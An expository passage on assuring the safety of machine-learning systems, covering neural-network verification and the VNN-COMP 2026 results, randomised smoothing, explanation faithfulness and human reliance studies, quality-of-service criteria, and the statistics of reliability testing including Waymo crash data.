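Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two ReLUs, one receiving x and the other −x. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU produces a value from 0 to 1, so bounding them separately shows only that the output is at most 2. Splitting the input range at zero gives a tighter bound. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and the output is again at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1.5.

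A method is complete if, given enough time, it always ends in either a proof or a counterexample. Constraint solving, an older complete method, passes the network's equations to a general solver. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) made this practical for small networks. It first solves the linear part while ignoring the ReLUs, then considers a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

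### The ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex became known for its results on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. A prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and scores five turn advisories. The system then issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues tested one of these networks at five arbitrary points, with δ at 0.018, to see whether its scores could change by more than a margin ε. At one point the network failed for margins of 0.01 and 0.02 but passed for 0.03. Whether it counted as robust there therefore depended on the margin the engineers chose, and no fact about aircraft determines what that margin should be. The proof for 0.03 took over ten hours on one machine.

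The original study of ACAS Xu also stated ten properties that the networks should have, which give 186 problems across the 45 networks. At first, each problem took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each counterexample is an input on which a network breaks the property, and an engineer can use it to correct the network or the property.

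### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branching and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a great deal from task to task:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
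|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 on larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The winner had no trouble with the largest network, VGG-16, but 77 of 200 problems on transformers less than a thousandth of its size remained unsolved. This is partly because some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the transformer task's designers had removed the images that simpler methods could settle.

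The 94% figure does not measure how robust networks are, because it includes tasks solved by finding a counterexample, and because the people who proposed each task chose the images, the size of the changes and the time limit.

The task closest to the braking car uses a smaller version of the object detector YOLO on 52-by-52-pixel images. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image. The winner proved it in 66 of 72 cases.

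Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim to have found a proof is much harder to check. On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported proofs for 123. No other tool contradicted ACT, but the task's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that the task may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, so an assessor would have reason to seek a second opinion.

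Rounding also causes trouble, because many verifiers model networks with exact arithmetic, whereas the chip in a car rounds at every step. The organisers now check each counterexample against one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in a borderline case could still differ on other software or hardware.

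### Randomised smoothing

Other methods give up certainty so that they can scale to larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an image, the method adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ.

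Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance R of the original, where

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. If p_A is 0.9, p_B is 0.1 and σ is 0.25, then R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

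The proof is based on the worst network consistent with these probabilities. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies shift with it, and some cross into the other class. The most copies cross if the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. In the example, such a boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the image, which is 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32, so no smaller shift can reduce the original class's share to one half. The proof does not depend on the network's structure, so it works for networks of any size.

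Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same class, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.38 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies that all get the same class, the radius rises to about 0.95. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) identifies the need for so many samples as the main practical difficulty. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car that relied on it would have to run its network on many noisy copies of every frame.

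Smoothing makes the classifier less accurate as well. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and can certify to a given radius:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger radius requires more noise, which lowers the network's accuracy by hiding detail. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that find this trade-off to be inherent in smoothing. A similar trade-off appears in the networks that researchers trained for the 2026 competition so that complete verifiers could handle them. One design classified 84% of its test images correctly when trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels,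 but only 57% when trained for eight. That would be a poor exchange for a braking system if it meant missing more pedestrians in ordinary conditions.

### From a robustness proof to a safe car

The radius of 0.32 is small in terms of pixels. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, it allows a change of about 82 levels to one colour value, about 2.6 levels to each of 1,000 values, or about a fifth of a level to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

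Fog or low sun can shift most of an image's pixels by dozens of levels, which puts the image far outside the region the proof covers. An image of a person carrying a mattress also lies far outside that region. The proof does help against minor sensor noise and deliberate tampering within the stated limit.

A network can be robust and still wrong, because local robustness compares its answer for x with its answer for x₀, not with the correct answer. If the detector fails to detect a wheelchair user in a photograph, a proof of robustness at that photograph guarantees that it will still fail when the pixels change slightly. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) constructs altered inputs, each surrounded by a region in which the classifier provably gives the wrong answer.

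Certified accuracy deals with part of this because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly. But it requires labelled images, and it is a percentage over a test set, so distribution shift can undermine it like any other test result. On the road, a verifier could in principle show that the network's answer for the current frame is stable, but without a label it can't show that the answer is correct. Recognising that a frame is unfamiliar requires a separate mechanism.

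### Proving more than pixel robustness

Researchers in verification can reasonably reply that their tools are not confined to small changes in pixels. The competition includes several properties that look much more like engineering requirements:

- Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, supplied networks that predict how much longer a mechanical part will last. One kind of property requires the prediction to stay in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Another requires it to move in the right direction when certain inputs rise or fall. Several tools settled all 62 of these problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.
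- In a set of control tasks, the property has to hold everywhere in the space of possible states, and a model of how the system moves is part of the problem. It includes a requirement that a system which starts in a safe set of states stays there. The winner proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six.
- For indoor robots, the property is that a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and refuted six.
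- In a task about distribution shift, a second network slants images of handwritten digits, and the property is that the classifier still reads them correctly. Several tools settled all 72 cases, 64 of them with proofs.

This answers much of the objection for systems whose inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write a requirement about distance, speed or wear directly as limits on the network's inputs, and a proof then covers every combination of inputs within those limits. The helicopter weight estimator, with its stated limits on 14 flight parameters, would suit this approach well, although the helicopter's true weight would still have to be measured.

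The reply is weaker for cameras. The permitted camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond. In the task with slanted digits, the proof covers the images that the second network can generate. If engineers used the same approach with a generator that drew fog badly, the proof would be valid for the generated fog but give little information about real fog. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes using simulators to write formal specifications for perception systems, which raises the same doubt about how accurate the simulator is.

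Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide a proof about a whole system into three parts. The environment proof shows that the system will be safe if its component has some property stated in real-world terms, such as distances and speeds. The embedding proof connects this property to one stated in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. The network proof establishes this second property. Existing verifiers can handle the network proof, and interactive proof software can handle the environment proof. The difficulty is the embedding proof, for which the slides show only question marks in place of a method. The embedding is little more than a change of units for ACAS Xu, but for the braking car it would have to describe how every pedestrian, in any clothing and weather, appears as pixels.

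### Would AI-written proofs change this?

AI is already reducing the work that verification requires. Two people at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write a tool called Vibecheck over two months, and it placed second in the 2026 competition. In the main track, it solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers.

Machine-checked proofs could also reduce the need to trust such tools. A verifier would have to output its whole proof in a form that a small independent program can check line by line. Who or what wrote the verifier would then matter much less, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require such proofs.

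The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, suggesting that people stop deploying powerful neural networks directly. He describes tools with which AI systems write ordinary programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. He reports success rates of 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language, and expects them to improve quickly. This approach could work well for the part of the car that decides when to brake, given the positions and speeds of the people around it. However, engineers turned to machine learning for finding those people in an image because nobody could write down the rules.

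Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, names two obstacles to programming with AI: models make things up, and people find it hard to specify what they want. A proof checker helps with the first because it rejects invented steps, but it can't detect a badly chosen theorem. An AI system could help draft the specification and search for cases it omits, but someone would still have to judge whether the draft matches what people need from the car. If a machine-checked proof showed that the detector finds every pedestrian a simulator can draw, the assessor would still need evidence from real roads that the simulator draws people, weather and roads as the car's camera records them.

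## Can explainability and quality of service be verified from the user's side?

When a car brakes hard on an empty road, its driver wants to know why it happened (explainability) and how often it will happen again (quality of service). A proof that the car's detector tolerates small changes in pixels is of little use to the driver.

### Who wants an explanation

A developer wants to know the cause of an error, such as the snow in the pictures of bears. An assessor wants evidence that the detector responds to people and not to the pavement around them. An operator, such as a radiologist given AI advice on a scan, wants a reason to accept or override the advice. A pedestrian hit by the car wants to know what went wrong and who is accountable.

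These people also need explanations at different times. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. The assessor needs a global explanation before approval, while the radiologist needs a local one immediately and a court needs a local one after the event. The driver has no time to read an explanation while the car brakes, so it can help only beforehand, by describing where the function works, or afterwards.

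An explanation that suits one group can hinder another. Auditors may want formal documentation that conflicts with the simplicity end users look for, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) warns that too much detail could delay an operator's decision at a critical moment.

The injured pedestrian asks for the fullest explanation. McDermid and colleagues note that the technical methods describe how a model reached an output but do not justify it. If the detector missed a wheelchair user because the training images contained hardly any, a proper explanation has to cover the people who chose the images. Legal duties to explain can be much narrower. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe in *Navigating Disagreement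 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The reasons must reflect factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

### How the methods work

For images, most methods produce a saliency map, which colours each part of the image by its importance to the output. Gradient methods work backwards through the network to calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. D-RISE, a perturbation method for object detectors, covers random parts of the image thousands of times and runs the detector on each version. Areas get a high score if they tend to be visible when the detector still finds the object, such as a person.

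A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. LIME, the best-known such method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's answers and fits a simple formula to them, often a weighted sum. The weights serve as the explanation, but the formula only approximates the network and may fail for a different input.

Other models are interpretable by design, because people can read the steps that produce the output. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, trust explanations most when they come directly from the module that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. Part of the braking car could meet this standard. If an ordinary program decides when to brake, its log can show that the detector reported a person 18 metres ahead with a confidence of 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5, but not why the detector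 reported a person there.

### Is the explanation true of the model?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behavior. The usual test for a saliency map is deletion. The tester blacks out pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and measures the detector's response after each step. If the map is faithful, the response should drop sharply early on, so a low average response across all steps counts as good.

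*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied this test to a pedestrian detector from the YOLO family. It used 600 detected pedestrians, 300 each from PIE and JAAD, two datasets filmed from moving vehicles. It compared D-RISE, which used 2,000 random masks per map, with EigenCAM, which needs only one run of the network. D-RISE averaged 0.112 and EigenCAM 0.350, and the lower score means D-RISE was clearly more faithful by this measure.

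That comparison is fair because both methods explained the same detections. Comparing scores across detections is much less reliable, because a weak detection starts with a low response, which keeps the average low and makes the explanation look faithful. The score's correlation with the detection's initial strength was 0.76. In PIE, D-RISE averaged 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. With an acceptance threshold of 0.1, the typical explanation of a doubtful detection would therefore pass and that of a clear one would fail.

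Even among detections of similar strength, PIE scored 0.034 to 0.048 worse than JAAD in the middle of the range. Florez-Zela concludes that engineers should validate explanations separately for each operating domain.

The experiment also excludes pedestrians the detector missed, who matter most to an accident investigator, because the method needs a detection to explain. Florez-Zela began with 6,000 annotated pedestrians per dataset. Even with the confidence threshold at 0.001, this requirement excluded 27% of them in PIE and 21% in JAAD.

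### Why there is no agreed scale

Deletion is one of many tests for explanations. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) mentions one software toolkit with over 30 metrics. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To illustrate two of these criteria, suppose the detector gives a person a score of 0.9, one explanation highlights the head, and another highlights the torso.

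| | Head | Torso |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only this part visible | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score with only this part hidden | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the highlighted part is visible, and it favours the head. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when that part is hidden, and it favours the torso. Neither test is mistaken, because a highlighted region can mean either that the part is enough for detection on its own or that the detector depends on it, and a saliency map doesn't show which.

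Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of faithfulness test has to depend on how the explanation will be used. For example, a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow should test comprehensiveness by hiding the snow. This seems right, and it means that a general faithfulness score that isn't tied to a specific use has little value in a certificate.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to models that read documents, and found that several faithfulness metrics did agree, moderately or strongly. Occlusion, which covers one part of the document at a time, was the most faithful method overall. But they judged two metrics unreliable, including a version of infidelity, the third criterion that Shanklin and colleagues examine. *EIVE* (2026) reports that on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, its own method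 does better than D-RISE when the tester restores pixels but slightly worse when the tester removes them. A supplier free to choose the metric could probably find one that makes its explanations look good.

Some tests are also too easy. One checks whether the importance scores add up to the change in the model's output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

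Blacking out pixels creates another problem, because a detector that has never seen a street with black patches may react to the patches themselves. To address this, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation must predict the effect of specified changes to the input within a specified tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. An assessor could check both conditions once someone had chosen the changes and the tolerance.

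Stability is a separate requirement for explanations. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* describes how slight noise in a heart recording can drastically move the area an explanation highlights while the diagnosis stays the same. A doctor would have good reason to distrust such an explanation. Stability alone is not enough, though, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable and explain nothing.

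### Do explanations help people rely on a system wisely?

Relying on a system wisely means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw a written explanation of the advice.

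| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the first row was statistically significant, but the fall in the second was not. Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but this would also happen if people simply agreed more often with a model that is usually right. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that participants had become better at telling good advice from bad.

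A second change to the display had a clearer drawback. Some participants also saw the model's outputs based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. They followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). At these rates, the extra information improves decisions only if the model is right more than about 55% of the time. Its accuracy may well be lower than that in difficult cases, where a human check is most valuable.

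Results from medicine are similar for saliency maps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. Of the 33 that assessed trust, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six tested safety experimentally, for example by including cases that the model got wrong, and only two of these found a benefit. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with saliency maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and when the maps led neurosurgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The review also cites an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions.

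The two studies that found a safety benefit showed clinicians similar past cases, or arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats make people compare alternatives, whereas people can view a heatmap passively. This is plausible, but the studies had only 16 and 10 participants.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. The interventions tested improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. This evidence suggests that explanations often make people rely on a system more, but only particular designs show signs of making them rely on it more appropriately.

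### Human oversight as a safety claim

A supplier may argue that a wrong output is harmless because a person checks it. To support this claim, the supplier needs trials that measure the share of wrong outputs the person catches and the share of correct outputs the person overrides.

The used-car experiment shows why both are necessary. At the experiment's rates, the model alone would make 250 errors in 1,000 decisions. Without explanations, people would catch 100 of these but overturn about 226 correct answers, leaving about 376 errors. With explanations, the total would be about 346, so human oversight would increase errors in both cases.

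These participants were amateurs pricing cars, and professionals may do better. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people judged teaching situations with AI labels that were sometimes wrong. When the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. Expertise helped, but a safety argument could hardly depend on a check that fails about two times in three when the AI is wrong. Oversight can still be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors, because an operator who stops a machine needlessly usually does less harm than one who lets a dangerous command through.

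Operators who do well in a trial may still catch fewer errors in service. To measure the catch rate in a reasonable time, the tester has to plant errors, which makes them more frequent than in ordinary work. An operator who has seen thousands of correct outputs in a row is likely to be less alert. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that people who trust a system too much may neglect to supervise it. Questionnaires about trust can't replace the trial, because they record attitudes and the safety claim is about behaviour.

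A driver cannot review each of the car's braking decisions in the fraction of a second available. The supplier could claim at most that drivers know when the braking function is off and then brake themselves.

### Measuring quality of service

Quality of service is easier to quantify than explainability, but the result depends on which driving hours are counted. Suppose a driver spends 300 hours a year on the road, 240 of them within the operational design domain, and the braking function is on for 228 of those 240. Its availability is 95% within the domain and 76% across all driving. A supplier can raise the first figure by narrowing the domain to exclude conditions in which the function often drops out, without giving the driver any more hours with the function on.

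Availability also does not show how the interruptions are distributed. The missing 12 hours could be a single fault lasting a few days' driving, or 14,400 dropouts of three seconds each. Mattioli and colleagues ask that a system not stop when the lack of output could be dangerous. A continuity criterion should therefore limit the length of dropouts and separately count those that occur with people nearby.

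A response-time requirement should set a deadline rather than an average. If a car's detector usually takes a twentieth of a second but occasionally takes half a second, the average will look fine, but at 50 km/h the car will sometimes travel about seven metres before it reacts.

These figures do not measure whether the answers are correct. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, notes that a model's performance can decline after the data change while processor and memory use remain normal. For example, a detector that no longer recognises people in winter coats can still process every frame on time.

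Graceful degradation means that a system loses its functions in a controlled way when something goes wrong. An assessor can smear mud on a car's camera and time how long the car takes to detect the problem, alert the driver and switch to a stated fallback, such as a lower maximum speed. Choosing the fallback requires judgement, because slowing down is sensible in a town but may be dangerous on a motorway.

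### Fewer missed people or fewer false alarms

Service and safety conflict most directly over false alarms. In an invented example, engineers test a car over a million kilometres, during which it should brake for a person 1,000 times.

| Confidence needed to brake | People missed | Needless hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 25 |

If the acceptance criteria allow at most five missed people and 100 needless stops, none of these settings passes. The engineers could try values between 0.4 and 0.5. If those fail too, they need a better detector, a second sensor or a narrower domain.

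Without fixed limits, the best setting depends on how many needless stops are considered as bad as one missed person. Of the four thresholds, 0.5 is best if that number is 20, 0.4 if it is 100, and 0.3 if it is 200. Testing can count the errors at each threshold, but it can't determine how to weigh them against each other. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car may reasonably accept many false alarms to reduce misses.

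But false alarms can also reduce safety by leading drivers to stop using the function. Liebherr and colleagues cite research in which false alarms reduced trust more than misses did, and they list disuse as one effect of too little trust. Suppose drivers can switch the function off, and that 15% do so at a threshold of 0.3 but only 2% at 0.5. Out of 1,000 occasions, the car would fail to brake automatically on about 152 at the lower threshold and about 28 at the higher one. The percentages are again invented, and some of the drivers would brake in time themselves. Still, the lower threshold could protect fewer people on the road even though it misses fewer on the test track, so a manufacturer should measure how often drivers turn the function off.

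### What an assessor can check

Standards for explainability tend to specify the kind of explanation a system must give. IEEE P7001, a transparency standard that Winikoff and colleagues discuss, has a scale from 0 to 5 for end users. A system reaches level 1 with general information on how it works, level 3 when it can answer "why?" about a specific case, and level 4 when it can answer "what if?". An assessor can easily check whether a system gives these answers. But a system that invents plausible reasons could satisfy the description of level 3, so Winikoff and colleagues add a question about how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to make them reliable.

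| Demand | Possible acceptance criterion | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Share of frames processed by a fixed deadline | How late is dangerous |
| Availability and continuity | Share of driving time with the function on, and longest dropout | How narrow a domain is still useful |
| False alarms | Needless stops per million kilometres | How many are tolerable to avoid one missed person |
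| Graceful degradation | Time from a planted fault to a stated fallback | Whether the fallback is safe in each setting |
| Faithful explanations | Error in predicting the effect of stated changes, in each domain | Which changes matter for the intended use |
| Useful explanations and oversight | Planted errors caught, and correct outputs wrongly overridden | Whether the trial resembles real work |
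| An account for injured people | Whether the manufacturer keeps and discloses the relevant records | Whether the account is adequate |

People can make much of this judgement before the test and write it down as criteria. A panel of drivers, pedestrians and safety engineers could decide how many needless stops are tolerable, and an assessor could then check the car against that limit. The panel can't set such criteria in advance for the explanation owed to an injured pedestrian, because what counts as a full explanation depends on the accident.

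## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

Once a panel has set a limit on how often the braking car may miss a person, an assessor has to decide how many people to test it on and how many misses to allow. The number of tests depends mainly on how low the limit is.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose the car misses each person with the same probability p, and one miss doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard of 95% confidence requires n to be so large that a car with a miss rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

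(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of 1%, the car has to get through 299 encounters without a miss. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

A test that allows no misses rejects many cars that meet the limit. A car that misses 0.5% of people, half the limit, has a 22% chance of passing such a test with 299 encounters. Allowing one miss raises the car's chance to about 32%, but the test then needs 473 encounters. The assessor has to choose between these plans beforehand. If they start with the 299-encounter test and extend it to 473 after seeing one miss, a car with a miss rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

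The 95% means that a car that does not meet the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular car meets the limit, because that also depends on how likely the car was to meet it before the test.

The formula also applies to hours of operation. Showing that catastrophic failures happen no more than once in a billion flight hours would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

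### Rates that testing cannot reach

Two papers from 1993 examined whether better testing methods could avoid this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this target fails on average once every ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure when testing one copy is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

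Speeding up the tests helps only if the system receives few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it would still need over a million years. The tester also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the test.

Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

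*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and removing them helps less. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

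A limit of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable, even though testing can't confirm that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Aviation authorities approve such software on other evidence, mainly about how engineers developed it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the argument that this practice is justified because enough testing is impossible. They point out that good development practice does not guarantee an extremely low failure rate, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing must be supported by a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible at present for machine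 learning. A learned component therefore lacks much of the evidence that could make up for the missing tests. It needs less of that evidence if the rest of the system can catch its errors, because it can then be allowed to fail more often.

The argument applies only to very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the budget. If the braking car is allowed to miss one person in 10,000, showing that it meets this target takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At the rate in the previous section's invented road test, 1,000 encounters per million kilometres, the car would have to drive about 30 million kilometres, which is expensive but possible for a large manufacturer.

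### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked this question about self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. According to the blog Driverless Future, RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. That would raise the figure to 291 million miles, a difference that hardly matters for planning.

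A more serious problem is that 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and one twice as safe would still have only a 22% chance of no deaths. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety. Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost reached their figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

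The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of them apparently the Waymo's fault. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars stopped at a red light. The second killed a motorcyclist in Arizona later that year. The third happened in Dallas after June 2026.

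If the first two deaths are the only ones in the 271.3 million miles, meeting RAND's standard would now take about 578 million miles. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because the national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while a death in a crash between a Waymo and other cars counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

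### What the crash studies show

Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so they give clear results after fewer miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provide a check on Waymo's own figures:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
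| What counts | Crashes with any reported injury | Crashes a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58.

The two studies handle unreported crashes differently. Driverless companies must report even very minor crashes, whereas human drivers fail to report about a third of the crashes that injure someone. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, but the reduction would still be roughly three quarters without that correction. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. They acknowledge that this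 is subjective, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes, so a few wrong judgements would not change the conclusion.

The results depend heavily on the comparison group. Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, and both leave out motorways. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, which matters because its benchmark for serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and its main cities have little snow. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

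About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle are also down by 82%. This is good evidence against the idea that empty cars explain most of the reduction.

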